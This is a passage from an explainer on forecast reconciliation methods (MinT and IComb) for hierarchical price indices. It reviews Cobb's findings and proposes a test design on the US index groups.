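In Germany, where reconciliation helped least, the models' headline forecasts were almost equally accurate whichever grouping Cobb used. That fits the same explanation, because combining forecasts that contain the same information adds little. France fits less well, because its models' errors differed widely but the gains were small.

The headline results are less informative. The tied and ordinary combinations were almost equally accurate, but Cobb designed the method to reproduce the ordinary average of the headline forecasts when the weights are equal. Neither combination beat the best single model for the headline, but both usually fell between the best and median models in accuracy, which is useful to a forecaster who cannot know the best model in advance.

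### Separating the two on a price tree

Cobb's tied method imposes the adding-up rule and brings in the other levels' forecasts at the same time, so the gain could come from either. A cleaner test would hold the tree and the test months fixed and vary the information in the base forecasts.

| Base forecasts | Source of any MinT gain | Source of any further IComb gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each index from its own history | Rule and information together | Information that the gaps miss |
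| Components from their own histories, added up | None possible, since there are no gaps | Information in other components' forecasts |
| Every index from the same predictors, with models chosen separately | Averaging out model errors through the rule | Very little, if the models use the predictors well |

The models in the last row have to differ, for example by using a separate lasso for each index. If every index had the same predictors and the models were estimated by ordinary least squares, the forecasts would add up automatically, for the same reason that IComb's do. MinT's gain in the first row would be due to differences in information if it mostly disappeared in the last row, and to the adding-up rule if it remained.

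Each row should also include the control that the tourism study lacked, a regression of each index on its own base forecast with the same kind of shrinkage. Only the gain over this regression should be attributed to IComb.

The eight major groups of the US index would be a sensible place to start. With a constant, IComb would need 10 coefficients per series, and estimating them from 240 months of stored forecasts would add about 4% to the error variance before shrinkage. With 59 items and a total, it would need 61 coefficients, which would add about 34%. MinT's single coefficient would add 0.4% in either case, so IComb without shrinkage could forecast less accurately than MinT even if the other forecasts contained useful information.

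Series in deeper trees have more gaps and shorter histories. In *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, Steinmeister and Pauly (2024) suggest applying MinT to small parts of the tree in turn. This was more accurate than existing methods in several of their simulations. A test on price data could apply the same method below the major groups.

The researchers should score the headline and the components separately, so that one large series does not decide the result, as the national total did for tourism. They could then repeat the test with one better-informed forecast, such as an energy forecast based on futures prices. If IComb improved the transport or food forecasts more than MinT did, the energy forecast would contain information about other prices that the gaps do not.
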